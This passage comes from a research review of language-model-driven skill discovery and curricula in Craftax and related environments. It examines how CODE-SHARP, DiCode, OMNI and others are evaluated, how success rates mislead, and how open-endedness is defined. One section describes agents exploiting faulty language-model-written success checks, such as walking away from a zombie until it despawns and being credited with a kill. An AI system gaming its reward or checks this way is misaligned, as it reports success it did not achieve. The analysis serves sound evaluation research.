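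The model's memory of a similar game was enough for most of the list, and its ability to read rules got the agents to iron. Following an unfamiliar recipe instead of a familiar one is a real ability, but it is closer to careful reading than to discovery. A person who had never seen Craftax could learn by trial and error that a pickaxe needs coal. CODE-SHARP gives its model success rates and rejected proposals but no record of what happened during play, so the model has little information for correcting a wrong recipe.

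Even without the code, CODE-SHARP's mean was 23 points above the 39.2% that OMNI reached with it. The newer language model may account for part of that lead, but it raised CODE-SHARP's own mean with the code by only about six points, from 67.2% to 73.3%.

### Was it enough to remove the achievements from the prompt?

Removing the 22 achievements from the prompt prevented direct copying, but the model could have known or guessed the list in other ways.

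The model might have memorised Crafter's list of achievements. Crafter has been public since 2021, many papers print the list, and Minecraft is among the most thoroughly documented games. The test without source code is weak evidence that the model had not memorised Crafter's rules, because it used Minecraft's recipe for an iron pickaxe when it should have used Crafter's. It could still have memorised the list, which is shorter than the rules and appears in more places.

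The rest of the code is a more serious leak. Craftax-Classic's inventory has 12 kinds of item: wood, stone, coal, iron, diamonds, saplings, and a pickaxe and sword in each of three materials. Each has an achievement for collecting or making it, so a model that knew nothing about the designers' list could recover more than half of it by proposing one skill per item. Deleting the word "achievement" doesn't hide this, because the designers built the inventory around the things they wanted players to do. The inventory is also part of the game's state, so the model probably still had this clue in the test without source code.

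CODE-SHARP's agents did much better on these item achievements than on the other ten, which is consistent with the language model having followed the inventory when it proposed skills. If it had worked from a remembered list of achievements, it would probably have proposed placing a stone as well. The pattern isn't conclusive, because the item achievements are also the ones that chains of prerequisites help most.

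A cleaner test would keep the code but give everything meaningless names and new recipes. Wood might become "item 4", and a tool might require two saplings and a torch. If the model still proposed a sensible series of skills, neither its knowledge of Minecraft nor the published list could explain the result.

### Arbitrary and altered rules

XLand-MiniGrid comes fairly close to that test. Its rules, such as combining a blue pyramid and a purple square to make a red circle, don't come from Minecraft, so remembered recipes are useless. CODE-SHARP's agents still did better there than those of the earlier systems, which addresses the worry about recalled recipes quite well.

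XLand-MiniGrid shows that a language model can turn arbitrary rules into working skills, but it shows much less about whether the model can discover those rules or tell which skills are worth having. The model had the source code, which contains all the possible recipes, and a template made for handling them. The finished program reads from the game's internal state which recipes are in force and gives the agent the matching instructions, so neither the model nor the agent has to discover the rules by experiment, even though they may be random. The human list of goals is also very easy to guess, since it consists of picking up each object and unlocking each door.

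The model worked without the source code in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, but common knowledge about fridges and cups is correct there. None of these tests combined unfamiliar rules with no access to the code, which would be the hardest case.

Zabounidis and colleagues changed Craftax-Classic's recipes after SCALAR had learned its skill descriptions, then measured how often the agents still collected a diamond. They changed the recipe for the crafting table and also changed the recipes for iron tools in three ways. With the original recipes, SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.1% of episodes and plain PPO in 34.8%.

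| Changed recipe | Plain PPO | SCALAR, old descriptions | SCALAR, corrected from play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Iron sword needs 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

When the pickaxe needed more iron, SCALAR lost almost all of its advantage with an outdated description, but regained it with corrections from play. Changing the sword's recipe made no difference to SCALAR because the sword isn't needed for a diamond. Plain PPO did much worse after that change, possibly because its agents also earn a reward for making swords and used their iron on them.

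A model can also learn facts from play that people left out. SCALAR's tutorial doesn't mention that a plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, or that the agent must eat, drink and sleep in the meantime. The model learned from the first successful attempts what the agent needed. CODE-SHARP's agents never ate a plant, although its model could read the ripening time in the source code.

These experiments are the best evidence here that a system can recover from a wrong belief about the rules, but the changes were small. Each altered one number in one recipe and left the ingredients and the order of the steps the same. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only games where the model's expectations are roughly right. They leave open whether records of play could correct a belief that is wrong about more than a quantity, and they suggest testing on generated games that violate common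 sense.

### Would a stronger language model need less help?

The main experiments with CODE-SHARP and DiCode used Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Mitsides and colleagues present this as an advantage because other researchers can repeat the work without depending on a company's service. With this choice of models, the results may also understate what a language model can do in these roles, since DiCode's return rose with model size and CODE-SHARP improved with a newer model even though it was smaller.

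Two of the 2026 systems used commercial models. SCALAR used GPT-5, and Pappalardo and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash to judge how practice on one goal helps with another. People had fixed the goals in both systems, so neither result shows whether a stronger model would generate better ones. Even with a Craftax tutorial, GPT-5 used Minecraft's iron requirement for a pickaxe, so a more capable model can still apply remembered rules instead of the ones it is given.

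It is also harder to tell whether newer models work out a curriculum or recall one. Bornemann and colleagues printed a complete archive of 93 skills with their prerequisites, and Mitsides and colleagues put the archives of five runs online. A language model trained on those archives could reproduce a good curriculum for Craftax from memory. Future tests will need games that people invent, or rules that a program generates, after the model's training has ended.

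## How is an archive of discovered skills checked?

A skill with a sensible name may still have a program that is broken, redundant or useless. Researchers therefore check whether the skills in an archive cover human goals, whether a planner can solve new tasks with them, how far they build on one another, and whether their code is correct. Bornemann and colleagues applied all four checks to CODE-SHARP. The score on each check can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the archive.

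### Matching skills to achievements

For each achievement on a human list, the coverage check finds the discovered skill with the most similar name and has the agent attempt it. The check compares names by converting them into vectors and measuring the distance between them.

The test always matches an achievement to the skill with the closest name, even if no skill in the archive completes that achievement. If no skill places a stone, for example, the test might pick the one for mining stone. A low score can therefore mean that the skill is missing, that the test picked the wrong one, or that the agent performs the right one badly. ELLM's agent takes the achievement's name directly as its goal, so bad matches can lower only the other systems' scores.

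The flat versions of the skills help to separate these causes. They have the same names as the SHARPs, so the test should pick the same skills, and the same agent carries them out. The agents collected wood in 89.2% of episodes with SHARPs and in all episodes with flat programs. This shows that they could collect wood and that a bad match alone can't explain the difference. The more likely fault is in the prerequisites of the SHARP that the test picked. Planting a sapling scored 39.8% in both versions, which fits a skill missing from some of the archives, since changing the route to a skill can't help if the archive doesn't contain it.

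A more reliable test would be to run every skill in the archive, regardless of its name, and record which achievements the agent completes during each run. This would show whether any skill leads to a given achievement, but not whether the agent can complete that achievement when told to.

For AI2-THOR, the simulated kitchen, Bornemann and colleagues gave each of their 98 achievements its own success condition and tested these conditions in the simulator, so a skill whose own check is faulty can't raise the score. The condition also has to change from false to true during the episode, so the agent gets no credit for a condition that was already true at the start. The weakness is the small sample of 16 episodes per achievement in each of three runs. CODE-SHARP's 16.7% for cooking a sliced potato amounts to eight successes in 48 episodes, and all eight could have come from one run.

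### Solving new tasks with the archive

Coverage tests skills one at a time. The four long tasks in full Craftax test whether skills work in combination. The planner writes the programs for these tasks, and its prompt allows only skills already in the archive. If none fits a stage of the task, the planner has to use the closest one. A high score therefore requires an archive broad enough to supply most stages, and skills that the agent performs reliably.

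A low score is harder to interpret, because a serious mistake in the plan could lower it just as a missing skill would. In the published program for the Dungeon task, the agent has to return to the surface and eat, but the planner chose a skill for eating snails, which live in the dungeon. This mistake seems to have had little effect, since agents returned to the surface in 68.9% of episodes and ate in 68.0%, averaged over all the programs for the task.

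The score therefore depends on the planner as well as on the archive, and the comparison with flat programs can't fully separate the two.

In another test, Bornemann and colleagues kept the planner the same but limited it to skills discovered up to a certain round, then repeated the test with later cut-offs. Scores rose as more skills became available. Crafting and Dungeon improved early, while Mines and Navigation, which go deeper, improved later.

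This is better evidence about the archive, because the planner's ability stays constant. If the fully trained agent carries out every plan, the gains come from the additional skills. If the agent from each round carries out that round's plans, some of the gain comes from extra training. Scores should rarely fall in either case, because a later archive still contains nearly everything in an earlier one. The point where scores stop rising is more useful to know, because skills added after it contribute nothing to these four tasks.

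Four tasks also leave much of an archive untested. The published program for Navigation names nine skills, which together with all their prerequisites make up a little over a third of the published archive. The remaining skills could be broken without affecting the Navigation score.

### Counting prerequisites

The third check uses the complexity score C, which measures how much a skill builds on others:

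$$C(\sigma) = 1 + \sum_{i} C(u_i)$$

where the uᵢ are the prerequisites in the definition of skill σ. The table works this out for a simplified archive in which the agent needs no separate skills for finding trees or stone.

| Skill | Assumed prerequisites | Calculation | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | none | 1 | 1 |
| Place a table | wood | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | wood, table | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 |
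| Mine stone | wooden pickaxe | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | wood, stone, table | 1 + 1 + 5 + 2 | 9 |

The stone pickaxe scores 9 although it involves only five different skills. Wood counts four times and the table twice because the formula adds a shared prerequisite each time it comes up. Some of that repetition reflects real work, since the agent has to gather wood several times, but it usually builds only one table.

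In CODE-SHARP's published archive, the same pickaxe scores 14 because finding a tree and finding stone are separate skills there. The agent does the same thing either way, so dividing the work into more skills is enough to raise the score.

The double counting grows quickly with depth. The same formula gives the published skill for climbing down from the Gnomish Mines to the sewers a complexity of 170, although it involves only 26 different skills.

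Mistakes also raise the score. Suppose the language model wrongly makes finding a cow, with a complexity of 1, a prerequisite for placing a table. The table then scores 3, the wooden pickaxe 5, stone 6, and the stone pickaxe 1 + 1 + 6 + 3 = 11. This needless step adds two points to the stone pickaxe's score and slows every skill from the table onwards. The published archive contains such a mistake in its skill for collecting saplings, which first sends the agent to find a cow even though saplings come from grass.

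Bornemann and colleagues found that the average complexity of the archive rose steadily from round to round. The rise shows that later skills build on earlier ones, because an archive of unrelated simple skills would stay near 1, but it is weak evidence that later skills are harder. Sleeping until fully rested scores 15 in the published archive, one more than the stone pickaxe, because the program first has the agent eat, drink and deal with any nearby zombies and skeletons.

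They also report that the planner's scores jumped when the complexity of the skills it used jumped. This was likely whether or not the skills were well designed, because a plan that reaches the Mines has to use skills with long chains of prerequisites.

### Auditing the code

For the fourth check, Bornemann and colleagues examined the skills that CODE-SHARP produced in three environments. The first two rows of the table give shares of the skills admitted to the archive, and the last row gives a share of the candidates that the language-model judge approved.

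| | Craftax-Classic | XLand-MiniGrid | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Wrong success conditions | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Approved by the judge but not learned | 7.1% | 11.7% | 18.9% |

Two skills count as exact duplicates only if their success conditions, other conditions and prerequisites are all the same. In AI2-THOR, some descriptions included a new chain of prerequisites that wasn't in the code, and the judge may have relied on the description.

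To find wrong success conditions, the researchers wrote a correct condition for each skill by hand. They then had an agent that was no longer training attempt each skill in at least 150 episodes, and compared how often the original and handwritten conditions were met. This catches errors that affect play, but it can miss a faulty condition if the agent never reaches a situation where the two conditions differ.

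The training trial also rejects good skills that come too early, so the last row can't be read as the judge's error rate. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean the judge is good, because a judge that approved only very easy skills would also get one. The figure is highest in AI2-THOR, where the language model had no source code to read.

### When a vanished monster counts as a kill

All the wrong success conditions were in Craftax-Classic skills for killing creatures. The faulty programs count any disappearance as a kill, so an agent can walk away from a zombie, wait for the game to remove it, and collect the reward.

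Suppose an agent kills a zombie in 15% of attempts, and in another 60% the zombie disappears by itself. The program reports a success rate of 75%. That false figure then affects the rest of CODE-SHARP:

- The skill's reward falls to about 1.3, when a true rate of 15% would have set it at about 6.7.
- The chance of picking the skill for revision is proportional to 0.25 instead of 0.85.
- The planner reads the inflated rate when it chooses skills for a task.

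PPO also trains the agent to walk away, because it reinforces whatever actions came before the reward. Trial training misses this problem, since the agent makes excellent progress on a skill that is easy to cheat at. The coverage check can catch it, because the game awards the zombie achievement only for a real kill. CODE-SHARP's agents earned that achievement in just 13.5% of episodes.

The audit didn't include the archives from full Craftax, where the published example has ten skills for killing a particular kind of creature. Two other skills, for killing eight creatures on a floor, use the game's own kill count and so avoid the error.

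That archive may also contain a different mistake. Its skill for placing a torch succeeds when a torch is present, but the dungeon's rooms start with torches in their corners. If the code matches the published description, an agent could succeed by walking into a room. The archive lists the same condition for a skill called EnterNewRoomFromCorridorLevel1.

### Skills that differ only on paper

Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't measure near-duplicates, meaning skills that have different code but do essentially the same thing. The published archive seems to contain many of them, since about a quarter of its skills share their listed success condition, word for word, with at least one other skill.

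Some of these are worth having. For example, one skill gets arrows by crafting them and another by opening a chest, which may be the only option for an agent in the dungeon. Others are hard to justify. Three skills have the agent stand near water in the Gnomish Mines, and two have it drink there. The second drinking skill, DrinkWaterLevel2Improved, seems to fit a category that the published prompt for proposing skills rules out, which is an existing skill with simple changes to its starting conditions.

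Near-duplicate skills make an archive look larger, and can also make it look more complex. For example, two skills both succeed when the agent reaches a dark tile in the Mines. One has a complexity of 21, and the other, which first sends the agent into the light, has a complexity of 80.

*OMNI-EPIC*, in which a language model writes tasks for a simulated robot, gives one way to measure the variety of tasks in an archive. The researchers converted each task's description and code into a vector, reduced the vectors to two dimensions, and divided that space into a grid. An archive's score is the number of grid squares that contain at least one task. Over three runs, the full system filled significantly more squares than versions without the archive or without instructions to look for interesting tasks.

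This measure gives little credit for close copies because they tend to fall in the same square. But it compares the text of programs rather than the behaviour they reward, so two programs that reward the same behaviour in different words could fall far apart. A stream of bizarre, useless tasks would also score very well.

### Would people find the skills worthwhile?

None of CODE-SHARP's four checks involves asking people whether a discovered skill is worth learning. The human lists come closest, but they can't be used to rate a skill that isn't on them. The earlier systems OMNI and OMNI-EPIC are meant to capture what people find interesting, so they are the natural place to look for human ratings.

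Zhang and colleagues checked OMNI's judgement against an "oracle", a set of labels they had written themselves, rather than against raters. In Crafter, the oracle treated the 15 chosen achievements as interesting and everything else as boring. Agents trained with the language model's labels did about as well as agents trained with the oracle's, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models can capture key aspects of what people typically find interesting.

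That conclusion goes further than the test, which compared how well the agents learned, not how often the labels agreed. In BabyAI, the other grid world, the agents' results were similar even though the oracle's labels and the language model's were evidently based on different ideas of what is interesting. Tasks there are chains of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. The oracle counted only single instructions as interesting, because the agents hadn't mastered even those. The worked examples in the language model's prompt, however, labelled several longer chains as interesting.

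*OMNI-EPIC* adds a running count of tasks that are suitably difficult, eventually solved, and interesting compared with earlier ones. The count kept rising for as long as the researchers ran the system. But this system too uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, so the count can't show whether people would find them interesting. A blind spot in the model could affect both the tasks it writes and how it rates them.

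In *OMNI-EPIC*, fifty participants judged whether the robot had completed its task, and their answers matched the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. In the one run described in detail, the robot passed the check on 16 of the 22 tasks it attempted. If participants had said yes at the same rate, but at random, they would have agreed with the check about 60% of the time. These results suggest that success checks written by a language model are wrong fairly often. They don't measure whether the tasks were interesting.

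## What can success rates not show about open-endedness?

Bornemann and colleagues present CODE-SHARP as a system for open-ended discovery, meaning that it should keep finding worthwhile new skills. Most of the evidence for it and the other systems consists of success rates on goals that people set in advance. An agent could do very well on those goals even after its system had stopped discovering new skills.

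### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable for that observer. These artifacts could be skills, training worlds or successive versions of an agent.

The observer sees the artifacts up to time t and tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T). A system is novel if

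$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far. A system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Suppose someone reads a skill archive in order. If they can guess the 40th skill fairly well after reading 20, but the 80th badly, that is a sign of novelty. If reading another 40 skills makes the 80th easier to guess, the archive is also learnable. An archive that continued with collecting two pieces of wood, three pieces, four pieces and so on would not be novel, because the reader would soon see the pattern. An archive of random programs would not be learnable if the earlier programs didn't help the reader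 guess later ones.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. In Hughes and colleagues' example, a series of new aircraft designs means nothing to a mouse, surprises and teaches an engineering student, and may hold nothing new for a superintelligent alien. Likewise, Craftax's designers would be harder to surprise than a newcomer to the game.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of one month. An experiment can establish open-endedness only up to the length of its run.

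### What a fixed list leaves out

A success rate measures how often an agent completes the tasks on a list, whereas open-endedness is defined by how each artifact compares with earlier ones. Two systems whose agents complete all 22 Craftax-Classic achievements every time would both score 100%, even if one stopped proposing skills once it had covered the list and the other went on to find 200 more. The list for full Craftax also rewards placing a torch, but gives no extra credit for placing it at the edge of the light, as one of CODE-SHARP's skills does.

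A single success rate also can't show whether an agent keeps improving, because it describes one moment. Repeated measurements can show this, but only until the agent has mastered every task on the list.

Craftax has a finite list of goals, but fixed rules don't rule out open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as open-ended for human observers. People improved by studying its play, but further training kept producing versions that could still beat them. A win rate alone wouldn't have shown this, because a program could also win every game in the same way.

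Agents are still far from completing Craftax's list of achievements. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported results on all 67 achievements for six groups of three agents. No agent completed any of the nine very advanced achievements in 184,320 test episodes. The native return is also the right measure for DiCode's stated aim, since Mitsides and colleagues want the agent to master one fixed game. But it can't measure whether a system would keep inventing worthwhile things to do.

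### Navigation: one set of results, two winners

Even on a fixed list, which of two methods ranks higher can depend on how researchers average the success rates. One example is the Navigation task, which leads from the surface to an enchantment table in the sewers. The geometric score averages ln(1 + s) over the stages, where s is the success rate in percent. The last column shows how much each stage favours the agent trained on the native reward (positive) or CODE-SHARP (negative) in this score.

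| Stage | CODE-SHARP, % | Native reward, then task training, % | Difference in ln(1 + s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the dungeon | 86.2 | 92.1 | +0.07 |
| Kill eight creatures there | 78.9 | 56.9 | −0.32 |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 59.8 | 38.9 | −0.42 |
| Kill eight creatures there | 12.6 | 9.7 | −0.24 |
| Enter the sewers | 0.9 | 5.6 | +1.25 |
| Find an enchantment table | 0.1 | 1.6 | +0.86 |
| Plain average | 39.8 | 34.1 | |
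| Reported geometric score | 12.7 | 17.3 | |

CODE-SHARP leads by a total of 46 percentage points over the three middle stages, which puts it 0.98 ahead in the sum of logarithms. The agent trained on the native reward leads by only 6.2 points over the last two stages, but this puts it 2.11 ahead. The formula gives more weight to gains from near zero, so small leads on two rarely completed stages outweigh large leads on the other three.

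Applying the formula to the averaged rates in the table gives 14.1 and 17.5, slightly higher than the reported scores. Bornemann and colleagues seem to have scored each run separately and then averaged the scores. This calculation reproduces the 1.26 they report on this task for the language model that played directly. It gives a lower result when success rates vary between runs, which would explain why CODE-SHARP's score differs more. Both calculations rank the two methods in the same order.

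The geometric score fits the idea of open-endedness better because it rewards the first signs of a new ability, but the result depends on very rare events. If CODE-SHARP's agents had reached the sewers in 3% of episodes and found the table in 1%, the same calculation would have given them 17.9 and reversed the ranking.

Neither average shows where the agents get stuck. Because the stages happen in order, dividing a stage's success rate by the previous stage's gives roughly the chance of getting from one to the next. After killing eight creatures in the Mines, agents trained on the native reward went on to reach the sewers about 58% of the time, compared with about 7% for CODE-SHARP's agents. CODE-SHARP's agents fought well enough to unlock the ladder but then rarely used it.

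### Equal returns, different skills

The native return hides differences in the same way. Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of DiCode, one with no prerequisite rules and one with the strict rules that kept agents from practising in the Gnomish Mines. The same 14-billion-parameter language model wrote the training worlds for both. The table averages three runs of each version over their last ten checkpoints, so its figures differ slightly from the final ones given earlier.

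| | No prerequisite rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 43.93 | 44.01 |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15.1% | 1.6% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Eat a bat | 14.1% | 0.5% |

Each of these four achievements is worth three points, so the differences add up to about 1.4 points of return. The agents under strict rules must have made up those points on other achievements. The strict rules removed nearly all fighting in the Mines, but someone who saw only the returns would conclude that the rules made no difference.

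The returns may differ, since the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2.8 to +2.6 points. Zhu and colleagues also picked the four skills after looking at the results. But the worst run without rules beat the best run with them on all four skills.

Averaging over fewer achievements can still hide differences between agents. Two agents trained on the hand-written curriculum without inherited progress had almost the same average success on the 18 intermediate achievements, 47.85% and 47.96%. The first entered the Mines in 3,274 test episodes and never defeated a gnome warrior, while the second entered in 2,801 and defeated one in 2,250 of those episodes.

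Success rates also depend on when researchers stop training. Halfway through, one of the three agents in the first hand-written group defeated a warrior in 68.5% of the episodes in which it entered the Mines, while the other two did so in about 1%. That agent had the lowest return of the three. By the end of training, the other two had caught up in defeating warriors.

An average success rate over many worlds also can't distinguish reliable skill from occasional luck. An agent with a 20% success rate might win every time in a fifth of the worlds and never in the rest, or it might win a fifth of the time in every world. Zhu and colleagues had their agents play each of 1,024 worlds ten times. None of the six agents trained on the full hand-written curriculum defeated a gnome warrior in all ten attempts at any world.

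### The coin-flip problem

Curricula can also use success rates to choose training levels, but this can favor levels where success depends on luck over those where the agent can learn. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies the learnability score p(1−p) as expected improvement. The success rate p is the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and 1−p is its room to improve. Choosing levels by this score beat older automatic curricula in four test domains, including XLand-MiniGrid.

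Rutherford and colleagues limit the method to deterministic games, where the same actions in the same situation always have the same result, and to tasks that are either passed or failed. A task decided by a coin flip would keep the top score forever, although there is nothing to learn from it.

Craftax could accidentally produce a task that depends only on luck. Suppose the agent succeeds if the first potion it drinks is helpful. The game reshuffles the potions' effects every episode, so if half of them are helpful, no agent can do better than 50% on its first drink. Based on success rate, this task would score as high as making an iron sword when the agent succeeds at that half the time and is improving quickly. Most Craftax tasks involve both skill and luck, because creatures move at random and the position of the iron is partly luck.

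A later version of the score, for games with more than two outcomes, has the same problem. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) multiplies the spread of an agent's returns on a level by a factor that is larger when the level's average return is close to the average for all levels. Curricula based on this score did very well on Craftax, but the definition still assumes a deterministic game. On a level with random rewards, the spread would stay large however long the agent practised.

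A steady success rate of 50% across the training worlds, like the one DiCode maintained, shows that the difficulty matches the agent's ability, but not that this ability is growing. If a curriculum alternated between archery and mining, for example, the agent could forget each skill while learning the other, and the average could stay near 50% without any lasting gain.

*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) reports the sum of p(1−p) over levels as an evaluation measure, where p is the agent's success rate on a level. This sum is a reasonable way to judge whether a set of levels suits an agent, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of the agent's ability. An agent stuck at 50% on each of a hundred levels would get the maximum score of 25, while an agent that had mastered all hundred would get zero.

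### What learning progress fixes

The usual way to identify tasks decided by chance, such as guessing a coin flip, is to measure learning progress, because success at them doesn't improve with practice. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), an earlier study in Minecraft, measures learning progress as OMNI does, by comparing a fast and a slow average of the success rate. The difference between the two averages falls to zero once the success rate settles.

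CODE-SHARP admits a skill if its success rate rises by more than five percentage points. Researchers estimate success rates from a limited number of episodes, so a skill decided by a coin flip can appear to improve. With 100 episodes before and 100 after, its measured success rate would rise by more than five points over one time in five. With 1,000 episodes each, this would happen about 1% of the time. How well the threshold excludes skills decided by luck therefore depends heavily on the number of episodes used for each estimate.

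Running more episodes also cannot show why a success rate has stopped changing. The agent may have learned everything it can, the remaining failures may be due to luck, or the agent may be stuck on a poor strategy that it could still improve. Learning progress is zero in all three cases, but only the stuck agent needs help. Learning progress is also zero before the first success, which is why it failed as a measure on the tasks involving a furnace and 64 pieces of wood.

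Learning progress is still the better guide of the two on the available evidence from Craftax. Pappalardo and colleagues found that it beat both random choice and a curriculum favouring goals of intermediate difficulty when all 256 of their goals mattered equally. But Zhang and colleagues found in OMNI's Crafter tests that agents learned fewer tasks when learning progress wasn't corrected for what random play achieves.

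Choosing better training tasks doesn't ensure novelty. An agent that learns to collect ever larger amounts of wood makes real learning progress every time, without discovering a new kind of skill.

### Why keep success rates at all?

Success rates are easy to collect because the game records achievements as the agent plays. They are easy to check because another team can run the few lines of code that define success. They also allow comparisons between studies. For example, the rerun of DiCode could be compared with the hand-written curriculum because both reportedly used the same 1,024 worlds. Measures of novelty have these advantages to a lesser degree, because somebody has to decide what counts as new.

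Most of the failures above come from averaging success rates, and researchers can avoid them by publishing the rate for every achievement in every run. Zhu and colleagues' full results, for example, show that agents trained on the hand-written curriculum earned a higher return than plain PPO agents but woke up after sleep less often. The real limitation would remain even with full results, because success rates only cover achievements that someone thought to list in advance.

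### Counting new challenges

*Enhanced POET* (2020) proposes a count that doesn't need such a list. POET and its successor evolve simulated terrains together with the agents that cross them. The measure, called ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved), adds one for each new environment that meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents the system has produced so far, including old ones.
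- The system eventually solves it.

The reasoning is that a system has stopped producing real challenges if existing agents can already handle everything it will generate later. The second condition excludes impossible tasks from the count. While the count keeps rising, the system is still creating and meeting challenges.

DiCode could use this measure by saving old versions of its agent and testing them on each new training world. If the curriculum were repeating itself, an earlier agent would find the "new" world easy. CODE-SHARP's admission test is similar, but it measures progress only from the current agent, so relearning a forgotten skill under a new name could count as discovery.

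ANNECS would clearly improve on a fixed list, but it has weaknesses. Collecting 20, 21 and 22 pieces of wood could count as three new challenges if each was difficult when it appeared. A coin flip could also count if the rules accept a 50% success rate as suitable difficulty and a few wins as a solution. *OMNI-EPIC* guards against such cases by also requiring each counted task to be interesting.

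Work outside games suggests ways to make such counts stricter. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) scores value and novelty separately. Value is the share of proposed changes to an experiment that are worth keeping. Novelty is measured at two levels of detail. A change is new at the finer level if it sets a variable to an untried value, but at the coarser level only if it uses a new variable or combination of variables. In Craftax, collecting 21 pieces of wood after collecting 20 would be new only at the finer level.

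The same work also counts ideas that depart from existing knowledge, which is a different test from being new to the system. CODE-SHARP's torch skill was new to the archive, but it would probably fail the first test because it is familiar to anyone who has played Minecraft.

*TerraLingua* (2026) studies a simulated community of language models that create written artifacts and can build on one another's work. The settings with the most novelty didn't produce the most complex artifacts. Complexity averaged 0.73 in a setting designed for creativity, where relatively few artifacts were highly novel. It averaged 0.60 to 0.63 in two settings with higher rates of novelty. In the more complex settings, the models extended existing artifacts instead of making isolated ones. *TerraLingua* concludes that novelty should count only when it comes with persistence, deep lines of descent and rising complexity.

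These additions suit a skill archive, where later skills build on earlier ones, but they need careful measurement. For example, CODE-SHARP's complexity score rises when a skill gains an unnecessary prerequisite.

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) instead defines open-endedness by whether an agent keeps acquiring information from its environment that improves its performance. It shows that neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite choice of actions is enough. If Craftax gave a point for every piece of wood, for example, a longer episode could always bring a higher return, but the agent would soon have nothing left to learn about chopping trees. This criterion rules out many false cases, but it is much harder to measure in a game than a success rate.

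### Testing on unseen tasks

If a system has learned something general, its agent should be able to handle tasks it wasn't trained on. The four long tasks in full Craftax test this. Bornemann and colleagues also tested whether discovered skills help with later learning. They took agents that had trained for 100 million steps in Craftax-Classic without human-given goals, and trained them for another 200 million steps on only the discovered diamond skills and their prerequisites. Their success rate at collecting a diamond rose from 16% to 63.2%.

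This shows that the archive contained a usable route to the diamond that the agent hadn't yet mastered. It doesn't show how much the earlier, general training helped, because the experiment didn't include new agents that practised the same diamond skills for all 300 million steps. If such agents had done as well, the benefit would have come from the programs rather than from what the agent had learned earlier.

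A transfer test is also a list of tasks chosen by people, although the agent hasn't seen them before. Rutherford and colleagues argue that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary. They instead generate 10,000 solvable levels at random, find the small share on which an agent does worst, and test it again on those. In a simulated robot navigation task, several methods had similar average success over all the levels, but agents whose training levels were chosen by learnability score did better on their worst levels. People don't choose the individual test levels in this method, but they still design the generator.

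A single transfer test also measures the archive at only one point in time. To learn whether skill discovery continues, researchers would have to repeat the test as the archive grows. Bornemann and colleagues did this with their four long tasks, which cover only part of the game.

### Running until progress stops

The most direct way to test whether a system will keep making discoveries is to run it for longer and see whether they slow down. AdA and POET were both impressive for as long as most experiments last. But according to Hughes and colleagues, AdA's novelty levelled off because its tasks weren't varied enough and its network was too small. They expect POET's to level off once its agents can cross every terrain that its encoding can describe.

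Ordinary training can also produce a return that is still rising at the end of a run, so a rising return isn't enough to show open-endedness. Between one and two billion steps, the two hand-written groups in Zhu and colleagues' experiments gained 8.0 and 5.7 points. Plain PPO, which has one fixed reward and no skill discovery, gained 5.3.

A curve can also flatten for reasons other than a shortage of new skills. In CODE-SHARP's long run, Bornemann and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value, so later updates changed the agent's network less. This schedule could explain some of the slowdown in the last rounds.

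A good plateau test would therefore hold the learning rate steady and track new skills separately from the agent's performance. When progress stopped, researchers could give the agent a larger network in one run and the language model a richer game in another. If the larger network restarted progress, the agent had been the limit, whereas if the richer game did, the system had run out of things to discover. CODE-SHARP's 100 rounds took about three days, so a run ten times as long would take at least a month, about as long as AdA trained before its novelty began to level off.
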